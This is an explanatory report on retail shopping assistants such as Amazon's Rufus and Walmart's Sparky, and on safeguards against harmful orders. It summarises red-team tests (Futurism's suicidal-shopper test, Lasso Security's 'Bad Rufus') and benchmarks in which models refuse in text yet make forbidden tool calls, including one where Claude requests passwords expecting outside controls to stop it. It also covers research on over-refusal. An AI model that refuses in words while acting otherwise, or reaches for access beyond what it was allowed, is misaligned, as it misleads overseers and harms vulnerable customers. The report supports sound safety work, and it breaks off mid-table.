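# Retail shopping assistants steered into harmful actions, and the safeguards against it

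## How a shopping assistant turns a conversation into an order

A shopping assistant is a chat system, built on a language model, that a retailer runs in its own shop to help customers find and buy products. The best known are Amazon's Rufus, which the company released in February 2024 and renamed Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, and Walmart's Sparky, which dates from June 2025. The first versions answered questions and suggested products. Current ones also put items in the basket, and Amazon's can pay for them.

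The change matters for safety because a customer's words can now trigger actions by software. The person asking for an ordinary household product may have just written about suicide, may be a ten-year-old on a parent's tablet, or may intend to hurt a neighbour. Retailers have several ways to control what happens next. Tool permissions limit which actions the assistant may take, for whom, on which products and up to what amount. Escalation interrupts normal service to show a crisis message, hold the order or pass the conversation to a member of staff. A written content policy defines what the assistant may say, recommend or sell.

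These controls depend on the retailer running the assistant. Retailers have much less control over general assistants that shop across many stores, such as Meta's Muse. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

### The parts of the system

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it needs surrounding program code to look up a price or charge a card. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, calls this code the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, processes the answer, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task.

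The model receives text that begins with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions (for instance, "recommend only products from our catalogue"). Descriptions of the tools, any account information the retailer passes on, and the conversation so far follow. Each tool is a function in the retailer's software, with a name and a few blanks to fill in. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the blanks in the right format, the harness treats it as a tool call and runs the function. The result goes back to the model as more text. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) describes the same loop and notes that a single task can take several rounds before the model writes its final reply.

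A shopping assistant usually runs the catalogue search tool first. The cart tool puts an item in the basket, and the checkout tool places the order and pays for it. Behind these tools, the shop's ordinary software handles stock, prices, payment, age limits and fraud. Most of that software is older than the assistant and works without it. Guardrails are filters or rules that check the model's input or output.

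Real assistants are more complicated than this. Amazon says Rufus uses several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model for its store, with a router that chooses between them in real time based on the type of query. The assistant also draws on customer reviews and outside publications, and it remembers details customers have mentioned, such as their children's ages. Two questions from the same customer may therefore go to different models, so a retailer that tests only one of the models has not tested the whole assistant.

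### An invented order for garden rope

Suppose a customer of an imaginary hardware shop types "I need rope for the garden". The harness passes the message on, and the model produces a tool call, here in simplified form:

`search_catalogue(query="garden rope", in_stock=true)`

The search engine returns a dozen products with names, prices and product numbers. Nobody has a reason to intervene with this customer, but there were already several chances to do so. A guardrail could have caught the message before it reached the model, or the model could have asked a question instead of searching. The retailer could also have left certain products out of the index that the assistant searches, which works no matter what the model produces.

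The customer mentions runner beans and asks which product would do. The next call fetches the details of one of them:

`get_product(product_id="R-204")`

The model receives the product's description and reviews and writes two sentences about them, and the shop's page shows a card with a picture and a link. A guardrail can check the sentences before they appear, but it may not check the card. If the page builds its cards directly from the search results, the customer can see a refusal with the product right below it. This is a refusal-action gap, in which the model declines a request in words while its tool call, or another part of the system, fulfills it.

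The customer says that one will do.

`add_to_cart(product_id="R-204", quantity=1)`

The customer's account has now changed, and a check outside the model becomes useful. This check is ordinary program code that allows or blocks a tool call regardless of what text the model has produced. It could block a product category, cap the quantity, or switch off the cart tool for some accounts. The customer can also look in the basket and remove the item.

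Last comes "order it":

`place_order(cart_id="C-88", address="default", payment="default")`

The shop may add a confirmation step, where the customer must approve the order before the software carries it out. The checkout code can reject the order, and the bank can decline the card. Warehouse staff can pull the parcel until the delivery van leaves, after which the shop can do very little.

If the customer had written about wanting to die earlier in the same conversation, that disclosure of distress would turn a harmless purchase into a possibly dangerous one, yet the four tool calls could be identical. This is a conversation-level risk, which someone can detect only by judging the request together with everything said before it. The harness passes the earlier message to the model, but the code that checks the basket receives only a product number and a quantity. That code, the most dependable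 check in the chain, cannot account for the customer's distress unless the retailer has built a way to carry a warning from the conversation to the checkout.

Sun and colleagues give some idea of how far a retailer can rely on the model, though they did not study retail. They put 400 harmful requests to seven openly available models in 16 simulated settings with tools, and varied how many ordinary tasks each model had completed beforehand. When the harmful request came first, the models behaved safely in 5.7% to 82.9% of cases, depending on the model. After twenty ordinary tasks, the range was 57.8% to 91.8%. These percentages do not carry over to Alexa for Shopping, because the models were small by commercial standards, the requests concerned matters like fraud and unauthorised access, and the simulated users asked for harm fairly openly, which a shopper in distress may never do. But many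 shopping chats are presumably short, and every model in the study behaved least safely when its history was short.

### Describing, linking, adding and ordering

It helps to distinguish four levels of action, because accounts of what a shopping assistant "did" often group together actions with quite different consequences.

| Level of action | What changes in the shop | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
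| Describing a product or its use | Nothing | No record to reverse, but the customer has read it |
| Linking to a product | Nothing; the product is a tap away | Leave the page |
| Adding to the cart | The basket saved in the account | Remove the item before checkout |
| Ordering | Money, stock and a delivery | Cancel before dispatch, return afterwards |

The software does more at each level, but the potential harm doesn't necessarily increase with it. Wrong advice about a household chemical can injure a customer who already has it at home, even if they buy nothing. A link leaves every decision to the customer, but it spares them the search and presents the product as an answer to what they just said. An item added to the basket stays there after the conversation ends, on every device where the customer is logged in.

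Amazon offers free cancellation within 24 hours for purchases that its assistant makes automatically, but many products can arrive before that window closes. Amazon (2026) reports that more than 1.5 billion items reached Prime members the same day or overnight in the third quarter of 2026. Returning an item gets the money back but doesn't undo any harm that occurred while it was in the house.

### Four kinds of customer

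A customer in distress is the hardest case for a shopping assistant, because every request may be ordinary and the customer may not be trying to deceive anyone. The sign of danger is a remark unrelated to shopping, which may come in a different chat. Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* explains that the assistant remembers conversations across the website, the app and Alexa devices such as Echo speakers. A remark to a kitchen speaker could therefore, in principle, be relevant to an order placed on a phone two days later. Whether a retailer ought to use such a remark, even to protect the customer, is a question of privacy. The page tells customers not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they do not want Amazon to use it, but this advice is of little use to a person in crisis. Blocking the sale is also not enough, because the customer needs help.

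A customer who intends to harm someone else has a reason to hide it, and may give a false purpose or spread the purchases over several chats so that no single chat looks odd. Refusal makes more sense here, and so do limits on products and quantities that apply to everybody, because they do not depend on catching a lie.

A child may order something through a parent's account without anyone meaning harm. The shop's software treats whoever is typing as the account holder, an adult with a stored card and address, and a message such as "order it" doesn't show the writer's age. The useful controls are attached to the account or the delivery, and an adult has to confirm.

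The fourth customer tries to cheat the shop with an invented discount or a false refund claim. The victim here is the retailer, which loses money and so has a strong commercial reason to find and fix the weakness. Tests of such fraud show how easily a customer's words can trigger a tool. Their lessons apply only partly to the other three customers, because code can check a claim about an order against the order record but has no such record for a customer's state of mind.

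In all four, the customer's own words are the cause. A third party can also plant hidden instructions in a product review or a web page for the assistant to pick up, but that is a separate subject.

### What the large retailers' assistants can do now

Amazon's assistant has moved through all four levels in under three years. At the beta launch in 2024, Amazon presented Rufus as a tool for answering questions, comparing product types and making recommendations, and did not mention any cart actions. According to the list of functions that Amazon updated on 29 October 2026, a customer can say "Add my frequently ordered cleaning products" and then check out with a tap, or photograph a handwritten shopping list and have the assistant add the items to the cart. The assistant can also buy a product automatically when its price falls to a target the customer has set, using the default payment method.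 On an earlier page, which offered this feature to Prime members, Amazon said such requests lasted six months unless the customer cancelled them. For some products that Amazon does not stock, a customer can use a "Buy for Me" button to have Amazon complete the purchase at another merchant's store with the customer's payment and shipping details.

Two of these functions let a purchase happen some time after the conversation. One is the price-triggered purchase, which goes through without a final review by the customer, who gets only a notification and the cancellation period. The other is Scheduled Actions, which Amazon introduced as part of the launch in May 2026. It lets customers instruct the assistant to add items to the basket once or on a repeating schedule, and they still review the basket before paying. A safeguard that looks for distress in the chat would have to detect it months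 before the order, or run again on the day of the order.

The same launch brought the assistant to Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen, which is shared in many homes. Amazon says customers with the newer Alexa+ can order on it by voice, touch or both. The assistant can also do more in a customer's account than before. Amazon's October list of its everyday actions has more than 100 entries, including changing delivery instructions.

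Walmart has moved in the same direction, slightly later. At Sparky's launch, Walmart (2025) described an assistant that would search, summarize reviews and compare products, leaving customers to add products to the cart themselves. The company already planned for it to do more. Chain Store Age, a retail trade publication, reported that Walmart wanted Sparky to answer "What's for dinner?" with a week of meals and the ingredients already in the cart. A month later, Fortune (2025) described a future version that would assemble a weekly order and place it after little more than a thumbs-up. Silberstein (2026), in *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays*, reported that Sparky had gained cart generation and visual recognition, which puts it at the third level. Walmart still aims to go beyond that level. At an investor event, a company speaker talked of putting weekly purchases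 "on autopilot" (Walmart, *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026*, 2026). In Australia, the supermarket chain Woolworths plans for its assistant Olive to place items in baskets with the customer's consent, as Roche (2026) reported in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*.

The only figures on how many people use these systems come from the companies themselves. Amazon says more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to October 2026, with interactions up 570% on the year before. The figure was 350 million at the end of July, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told analysts in November that use of Sparky in the United States had more than doubled in a year, according to a Chinese-language summary of the call, 格隆汇's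 *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026).

Some of Amazon's growth may come from the assistant's new position. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but its successor's answers appear by default in the search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), so a person can use it without intending to. Amazon and Walmart also report that people who use their assistants buy more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that users in the United States spend 50% more per order, according to Constantin. *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reports Walmart's claim that its users' baskets are 40% larger. Neither number shows that the assistant caused the extra spending, because people who were already going to buy a lot may be more likely to ask for help. Both do help explain why retailers want the step from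 conversation to order to be short. None of these figures measures how many orders an assistant placed by itself, or how many conversations included a customer disclosing distress.

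## The Rufus test: rope offered after a shopper spoke of suicide

The best documented case of a shopping assistant failing a customer in distress comes from a test by Futurism, a technology news site. Its reporters posed as a suicidal shopper and made a series of requests to Amazon's Rufus, which Amazon renamed after the test, in May 2026.

Rufus refused every direct request for a means of suicide that the article describes, including one phrased in slang. It often added encouragement and a helpline number, though the number was frequently wrong. In one conversation, Rufus declined to help the supposed customer die and correctly gave 988, the American crisis line. But when the reporters asked for Amazon's strongest ropes in their next message, Rufus replied with links to several products and sales copy praising them. Futurism remarked that a human shop assistant who had just heard the first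 request would have understood the second.

Rufus only supplied links and did not add anything to a cart or place an order. Futurism did not report a failure rate, the number of conversations, or whether its reporters repeated the rope request and got a different answer. Language models can respond differently to the same words, so one bad exchange proves that the failure can happen, but not how often.

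### What Amazon changed

An Amazon spokesperson told Futurism that Rufus had gone through red-teaming before its public launch, meaning testers had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. In its statement, the company said that customer safety was a top priority and that generative AI was still in its early days. It named one specific fix, to the helpline number, and did not mention rope.

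Soon after the reporters contacted Amazon, they noticed two changes. Rufus now often answered their crisis messages with what looked like a pre-written text containing the 988 number. It had also begun to decline questions about rope, the product they had specifically flagged, when those questions followed messages about death or suicide. It did not treat other possibly dangerous products the same way.

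The repair therefore covered little beyond the reported example. Such fixes are common in software but work poorly for this problem, because someone has to think of each product before a customer in crisis asks for it. After the repair, Rufus declined rope only when the shopper had talked of death, so some part of the software must have had access to the earlier messages. Whatever had gone wrong with its memory before, the remaining gap was in the list of products.

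### Where the earlier message gets lost

Amazon's statement did not explain the original failure, so the cause is a matter of inference. Three ordinary design faults could each produce it.

One possible explanation is that the shop judges only the product. Retailers usually set rules by product, such as an age limit for knives or a limit on packs of a medicine. Rope has no such rule and hardly needs one. A check based only on the item will therefore allow the sale of rope, which is the right result for almost every customer.

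Another possible explanation is that the earlier message never reaches the component that finds the products. A search call contains a few words about the item and nothing about the person asking. This may not matter if the model that wrote the call received the whole conversation. But the software running the model may trim old messages to save money, or a router may send a plain product question straight to the search engine. Rufus showed signs of losing context in this way. In another of Futurism's conversations, it wrote that there were people who could help. When the reporter asked who those people were, Rufus replied that it lacked the context to tell, even though the question was about its own previous message.

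The third possible fault is in the guardrail. A filter that checks one message at a time will catch the mention of suicide and trigger a refusal, but it will let through the next message, which asks about rope and contains no alarming word. Such a filter would produce firm refusals followed by normal service, but so would a model with no access to the earlier messages.

These faults need separate fixes, because a retailer can send the model a longer conversation history and still have a filter that checks each message on its own.

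### How much a disclosure changes the odds

A made-up example shows why the earlier message matters so much. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 other rope requests for every one from a person who means to use the rope for self-harm, so the prior odds are 1 to 100,000. A rule against recommending rope would turn away 100,000 gardeners, sailors and removal firms for each person at risk, and no shop would adopt it.

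Now suppose the customer has disclosed suicidal thoughts just before asking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, has a simple form when written in odds:

odds after the disclosure = prior odds × (share of at-risk requests that follow a disclosure ÷ share of other requests that follow one)

If, for example, half of the at-risk requests followed a disclosure and only one in 20,000 of the others did, the fraction in brackets would be 10,000. The new odds would be 10,000 to 100,000, or 1 to 10, so about 9% of requests that follow a disclosure (one in eleven) would be dangerous.

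The rope is the same product at the same price. Most of the customers in this group would still want it for something harmless, but a 9% chance that a link will contribute to a suicide attempt is far too high for an automatic recommendation. The result depends heavily on the factor, which is the number a retailer would find hardest to measure:

| Factor | Odds after the disclosure | Probability | Harmless requests held up for each dangerous one |
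|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |

OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about one in 670, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). This suggests caution about the higher rows. If ordinary rope buyers made such disclosures as often, the factor could not exceed about 670 even if every person at risk made one, and the probability would stay below 1%. But OpenAI's figure covers a week of conversations with a general chatbot, to which people bring their private troubles. Among people who want rope for a boat, such a disclosure to a shop's assistant one minute before the request must be much rarer. The factor of 10,000 is plausible, if at all, because the two messages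 are so close together, and a longer gap would make the first weaker evidence of the reason for the second.

### Models that have both facts and miss the link

Passing the whole conversation to the model is necessary, but it may not be enough. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, examined whether language models could replace therapists. In one of their prompts, a person mentions having just lost a job and asks a question about local geography whose answer could help someone attempt suicide. Both parts were in a single message, so the model didn't need earlier messages to connect them. The researchers counted a response as appropriate if it withheld the information.

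Even with a system prompt built from clinical guidelines, models responded appropriately to the prompts about suicidal thoughts only around 80% of the time. Across all the symptoms tested, which included delusions and mania, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models scored below 80%, while sixteen human therapists scored 93%. In one exchange, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, but still answered the question. The experiment was small, with two prompts for each symptom. A lost job is also a much weaker sign of suicidal intent than anything Futurism typed, since many people who lose their jobs have innocent questions about their city. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how models handle mental health crises, describes the same weakness. Models gave neutral or even instructional answers to sensitive queries when they should have asked why the user was asking.

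*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on multi-turn dialogues that include images, describes a sequence closer to the Rufus conversation. In its case studies, several models refused an unsafe request, then gave detailed guidance once the user rephrased it as questions that looked legitimate in isolation. These models answered the later questions without taking the refused request into account. Only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused, with a clear reason, once the unsafe purpose became explicit. Unlike Futurism's supposed customer, the users in these cases were hiding a bad intention, and the case studies don't measure how often models fail this way.

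Newer models are better at recognising an open statement of risk. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), which used posts expressing suicidal thoughts, recognition of the risk ranged from 50% for Phi-4-mini, a small model, to 96–98% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. This difference matters to a shop that sends simple queries to cheaper models. Models do less well when the signs are subtle and emerge slowly. The company Mpathic built a benchmark, mPACT, in which psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. Axios reported the findings in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Three months later, Axios' *Study* (2026) again reported that leading chatbots were improving on overt signs of suicidal intent but struggled with subtle ones over longer periods.

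In 2025 OpenAI conceded that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported. A later company post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), explains that a request that appears ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. This describes the Rufus failure almost exactly, though the post does not mention Amazon. OpenAI trained its models on such cases, and in its own tests, safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm improved by 50%. It did not publish the starting level, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model still fails. The updates also concern ChatGPT, so a shop that builds its assistant on another model cannot assume it benefits.

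### U-SafeBench: the same purchase, a different customer

The study closest to shopping, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025), gave models the customer's situation directly. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, tests "user-specific safety", which means whether a model refuses a request that would be safe for most people but is dangerous for this user. One example is an order for beer from a person with alcohol use disorder.

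The researchers wrote 157 user profiles, each naming a medical condition or a criminal record, and paired them with 1,507 instructions that would be risky for the user described. They produced many of the shopping requests from a template, "I want to buy" followed by a product that medical sources rule out for people with the condition. The model received the profile and the instruction together. A second model judged whether the first model refused or complied, and it agreed with human judges on 92 of 100 sampled answers. The safety score is the share of risky instructions that the model refused. To measure helpfulness, the researchers replaced the profiles for 429 instructions with harmless ones, such as a healthy adult without a criminal record, and counted how often the model complied.

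They tested eighteen models: fifteen general ones and three versions of Llama Guard, a model built to classify harmful content. The column for agent tasks covers instructions to do something, such as buy a product, rather than answer a question.

| Model | Safety, all instructions | Safety, agent tasks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 23.3% | 80.0% |
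| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 16.9% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 0.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.8% | 0.3% | 94.4% |
| Average of all eighteen | 18.6% | 9.9% | 81.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best safety score. The average score on questions was 43.1%, more than four times the average on agent tasks. The Llama Guard result is the most important one for retailers, who might well buy this type of filter as a guardrail. Llama Guard let almost every dangerous purchase through because it judged the purchases without considering the customer, and they were not dangerous without that context.

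A simple prompt change helped some models. The researchers asked the model to list what it should avoid doing for this user, then to respond taking that list into account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.8% to 83.5% and also became slightly more helpful. The average for the fifteen general models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got worse.

These scores are weak evidence of how often a current shop's assistant would fail. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they made no purchases. The researchers scored only written responses of at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The test was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers told the model the condition, so it did not have to infer it from a chat.

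The researchers measured helpfulness only with harmless profiles, so a model could get full marks for both safety and helpfulness by refusing every request from anyone whose profile named an illness or a criminal record and serving everybody else. Some of the refusals that the benchmark rewards are also debatable. One example treats selling margarita ingredients to a person with depression as unsafe, and many people with depression would find that refusal insulting. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) starts from the same premise, that identical advice carries different risks for different people, and proposes that evaluators consider the user's circumstances when judging it. Neither that premise nor the U-SafeBench scores settle how much a shop may restrict a customer because of an illness.

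### Have the assistants improved since?

No one appears to have published a comparable crisis test of Alexa for Shopping or Walmart's Sparky. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark for shopping with language models, does test whether a model notices a safety trap, but the trap is in the question, so a model can pass without remembering anything. The investment research firm Bernstein compared Alexa, Sparky and three general chatbots on finding products, confirming prices and completing payment, according to a short summary, *Walmart’s Sparky Delivers Transaction-Ready Precision but Lacks Assortment Breadth*, which mentions no crisis test.

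Amazon says its assistant now bases personal suggestions on the conversation and on each customer's shopping activity, so the current system probably has access to the information that Rufus seemed to lose. Outsiders don't know whether a disclosure of distress changes what the assistant recommends afterwards, though Amazon could test this in an afternoon.

### How long a disclosure should count

A shop that keeps a record of shoppers' distress will sometimes treat people worse for having mentioned it. In the invented example, even the strict case holds up ten harmless requests for each dangerous one. Those ten might include someone who made a bleak joke, a novelist, and a person who did feel suicidal but needs the rope for a tent. How serious this objection is depends on what the shop withholds and for how long.

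Amazon's fix was a product-specific block that made the assistant decline to discuss rope after a shopper spoke of suicide. This barely affects ordinary buyers, since the assistant still helps with other products and with requests such as dinner. But Futurism found that the block doesn't cover products missing from its list.

A block for the whole session is broader. From the disclosure until the end of the conversation, the assistant stops recommending anything from a long list of risky categories, or stops selling altogether. Stopping all sales covers products that nobody thought to list, but it also means refusing groceries to someone who may badly need an ordinary task to go well. Either way, the assistant should keep talking to the customer. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of eight models, argues that a model can firmly refuse to give self-harm instructions without refusing to discuss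 the distress a user discloses alongside the request. A session block ends with the conversation, which limits the damage from a false alarm but also lets a customer escape the block by opening a new chat.

A lasting mark on the account would prevent that escape. Danger does carry over between conversations, which supports such a mark, and OpenAI thought this important enough to build a system for it. But the odds that a marked shopper's request is dangerous fall with time. If the factor in the invented example fell from 10,000 to 100 after a month, the mark would hold up a thousand harmless requests for each dangerous one. It would also apply to everyone who shops through the account, including a partner or teenager who never mentioned suicide.

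*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of how such a mark might affect ordinary service. Models were given tasks to carry out with tools, and the few lines about the user at the top were varied. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no such lines, 38.1% with a bland description of the user's job and hobbies, and 46.0% when that description ended by disclosing a mental health condition. The description therefore added about ten percentage points, and the disclosure about eight more. Other models changed less, and the effect of the disclosure was not always statistically significant. The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, which may explain the high refusal rate even without a description, and a request for garden rope would probably be refused less often. But a lasting mark would put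 a similar disclosure before every request the customer makes, for years.

Such a record can also hurt a customer when the assistant refuses nothing. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant brings up a stored sensitive disclosure when the user's current question gives it no reason to. If a customer once wrote about suicide and now wants a birthday present for a nephew, the assistant should not mention the earlier disclosure. A longer memory also doesn't reliably make a model more careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how personal history can lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. If a customer has chatted about sailing for years, a request for rope can look innocent even when the customer is suicidal.

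ChatGPT can keep short factual notes about earlier warning signs after a session ends, without storing them permanently. A specially trained model writes these notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In its internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%, and users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and it would be a serious mistake to record on a shopping account that a customer is suicidal when they are not.

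On this evidence, the most defensible arrangement for a shop is to block a broad list of risky categories for the session, then keep a note that affects only those categories and expires within days. A permanent mark burdens ordinary buyers too much for the little it adds. The published studies don't settle whether the note should last one day or seven. They do suggest keeping it from the model after the conversation ends, because a single sentence about mental health affected unrelated tasks in Yildirim's experiment. The cart and checkout code needs only a list of categories and an expiry date to apply the restriction, not a record of what the customer wrote.

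## Refusing in words while still supplying the product

In July 2024, five months after Amazon released Rufus, two researchers at Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, tried to make it misbehave. *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) reports that when they asked for the products needed for a robbery, Rufus replied that it couldn't help, but the page showed links to matching products below the reply.

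They also asked Rufus where to buy a corrosive chemical, and it declined. When they asked for the chemical and an item of clothing in one message, Rufus refused to help with the clothing but listed places to buy the chemical. The first refusal may have been too strict, since people buy such chemicals for ordinary jobs. The second reply was wrong either way, because Rufus refused to help with the harmless item.

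This is a security vendor's account of an early version of Rufus. It includes screenshots but no count of attempts, and it ends by promoting Lasso's services. Its value is as a historical record of a refusal-action gap in a working shop. The rope exchange that Futurism recorded was a different failure, because Rufus did not refuse the request.

### How a page can refuse and sell at once

Dror and Lanyado blame the way Amazon combined guardrails with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents or products and passes them to the model before it writes a response. This is an educated guess, because they had no access to Amazon's code, but the design can easily produce the behavior they saw.

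A shop may send the customer's message to a language model and a search engine at the same time. The model writes a reply, which a guardrail checks, while the search engine finds the closest matches to show as product cards. If the guardrail replaces the reply with a refusal, the customer still sees the cards, because the guardrail isn't connected to the search results.

The same thing can happen when the steps run in sequence. The search comes first because the model writes about its results. By the time the guardrail rejects the draft, the page already lists the products, and replacing the text doesn't remove them.

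The mixed request is harder to explain. The software may have split the message into two searches and attached the refusal to the wrong one, or the model may have garbled its answer. Lasso's screenshots don't show which of these happened.

A retailer can fix the display with ordinary programming. The guardrail sends a signal whenever it blocks a reply, and the page shows no products while the signal is on. This fails if the model writes the refusal itself, since the guardrail then blocks nothing and sends no signal. Hiding products also doesn't stop the model from changing the customer's basket by calling the cart tool in the same turn as it refuses.

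Some browser agents, which are models that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, have apologised, declined a harmful task, and then carried on with it. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) found this in some logs from the tests reported in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They used BrowserART, their benchmark of 100 harmful tasks, most of them on imitation websites. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The increase was much smaller for some other models, including Claude 3 Opus. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a second experiment, in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them on its own.

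### A hundred invented requests

A chat test can mislead a retailer about how safe its shopping assistant is. Suppose a tester first gives the model 100 requests it should refuse, in a plain chat without tools, and it refuses 90. The retailer might conclude that its assistant is 90% safe.

The tester then repeats the 100 requests in the working shop and checks both the reply and what the software did. A product counts as supplied if the page showed it or the cart tool added it to the basket.

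| | Product not supplied | Product supplied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply refuses | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Reply does not refuse | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The assistant withheld the product in 65 cases. Testing in plain chat overstated the assistant's safety by 25 points, and reading only its replies in the working shop would still have overstated it by 15 points.

Studies published in 2026 turn such counts into percentages in three ways, which give very different results for the same assistant. The first is the share of requests refused in the shop that still ended with the product supplied. Here that is 20 of 80, or 25%. The second is the share of supplied products that came with a refusal, 20 of 35, or 57%. The third is the share of requests refused in the plain chat that led to a product in the shop. If 27 of 90 did, the rate is 30%.

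### Mind the GAP: refusals and forbidden calls in the same conversation

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran the most detailed test of whether a model's actions match its refusals. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

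Each field had seven harmful scenarios, such as obtaining confidential patient records. Two were plain requests, and the other five used known tricks for getting past a refusal. With repetitions and variations, the experiment produced 13,533 harmful conversations and 3,887 ordinary ones for comparison. One program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions, so this part of the scoring did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the reply. A second program searched the model's final message for phrases of refusal.

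Every harmful conversation fell into one of four categories. In the safe category, the model made no forbidden call. In the GAP category, which gives the benchmark its name, the model refused in text but made a forbidden call. In the third, which Cartagena and Teixeira call LEAK, the model made a forbidden call and private data then appeared in its reply. In the last, the model made a forbidden call, but its text contained neither a refusal nor private data.

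The researchers also varied the system prompt. The neutral version was an instruction to use the tools to help the user. A safety version added instructions to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal rather than proceed. A third version included encouragement to call tools first and use all of them. The table gives the results under the safety prompt, which was the most favourable prompt for five of the six models. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the published, rounded figures.

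| Model | No forbidden call | Refusal in text, forbidden call made | Forbidden call, private data in reply | Other forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 7% | 19% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 6% | 22% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 4% | 31% | 5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 7% | 32% | 23% |

Refusals with a forbidden call were a small part of all conversations, 219 in total under this prompt. They were a larger share of refusals, and that share is what matters to a retailer who counts every refusal as a safe outcome. Under the safety prompt, it ranged from 1.0% (Claude) to 31.3% (DeepSeek). Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

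The prompt generally made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of conversations under the safety prompt and 16% under the encouraging one. Retailers want their assistants to show products, and a system prompt that urges this for every question is probably closer to the encouraging prompt than to the other two.

The timing of the scoring makes these numbers harder to interpret. The researchers scored the last message, after all tool calls had finished, so a model could have fetched the data, read it and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a failure because the request for data had already gone through. In a shop, the consequence would depend on the tool. A product search followed by a refusal does no harm if the page hides the results, but an item added to the basket stays there even if the model then refuses.

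The other complication is that some models seemed safe because they rarely used tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of the harmful conversations. In conversations with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Those rates are low partly because, in most of the fields, the study forbade any call to a tool that read sensitive data. Still, a shopping assistant has to search the catalogue for almost every customer, so it can't stay safe by avoiding tools, as Claude mostly did.

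In the logs, GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced private details with placeholders in its reply but included the real details in its tool calls. In another run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had identified an attempt to manipulate it, and listed rules for not cooperating. It then concluded that the tools' own access controls would determine what it could access, and requested four passwords and keys. The controls blocked that request, but nothing would have stopped it in a shop without such checks outside the model.

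### Behavior Beyond Text: the same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) measured the gap by comparing separate runs. The study used 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, written in groups of three: one for plain chat, one with tools available, and one with tools in which the user also applied pressure or used a trick. Half were harmful, which gave 384 harmful groups for each of five openly available models. The researchers then counted how many of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run.

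| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
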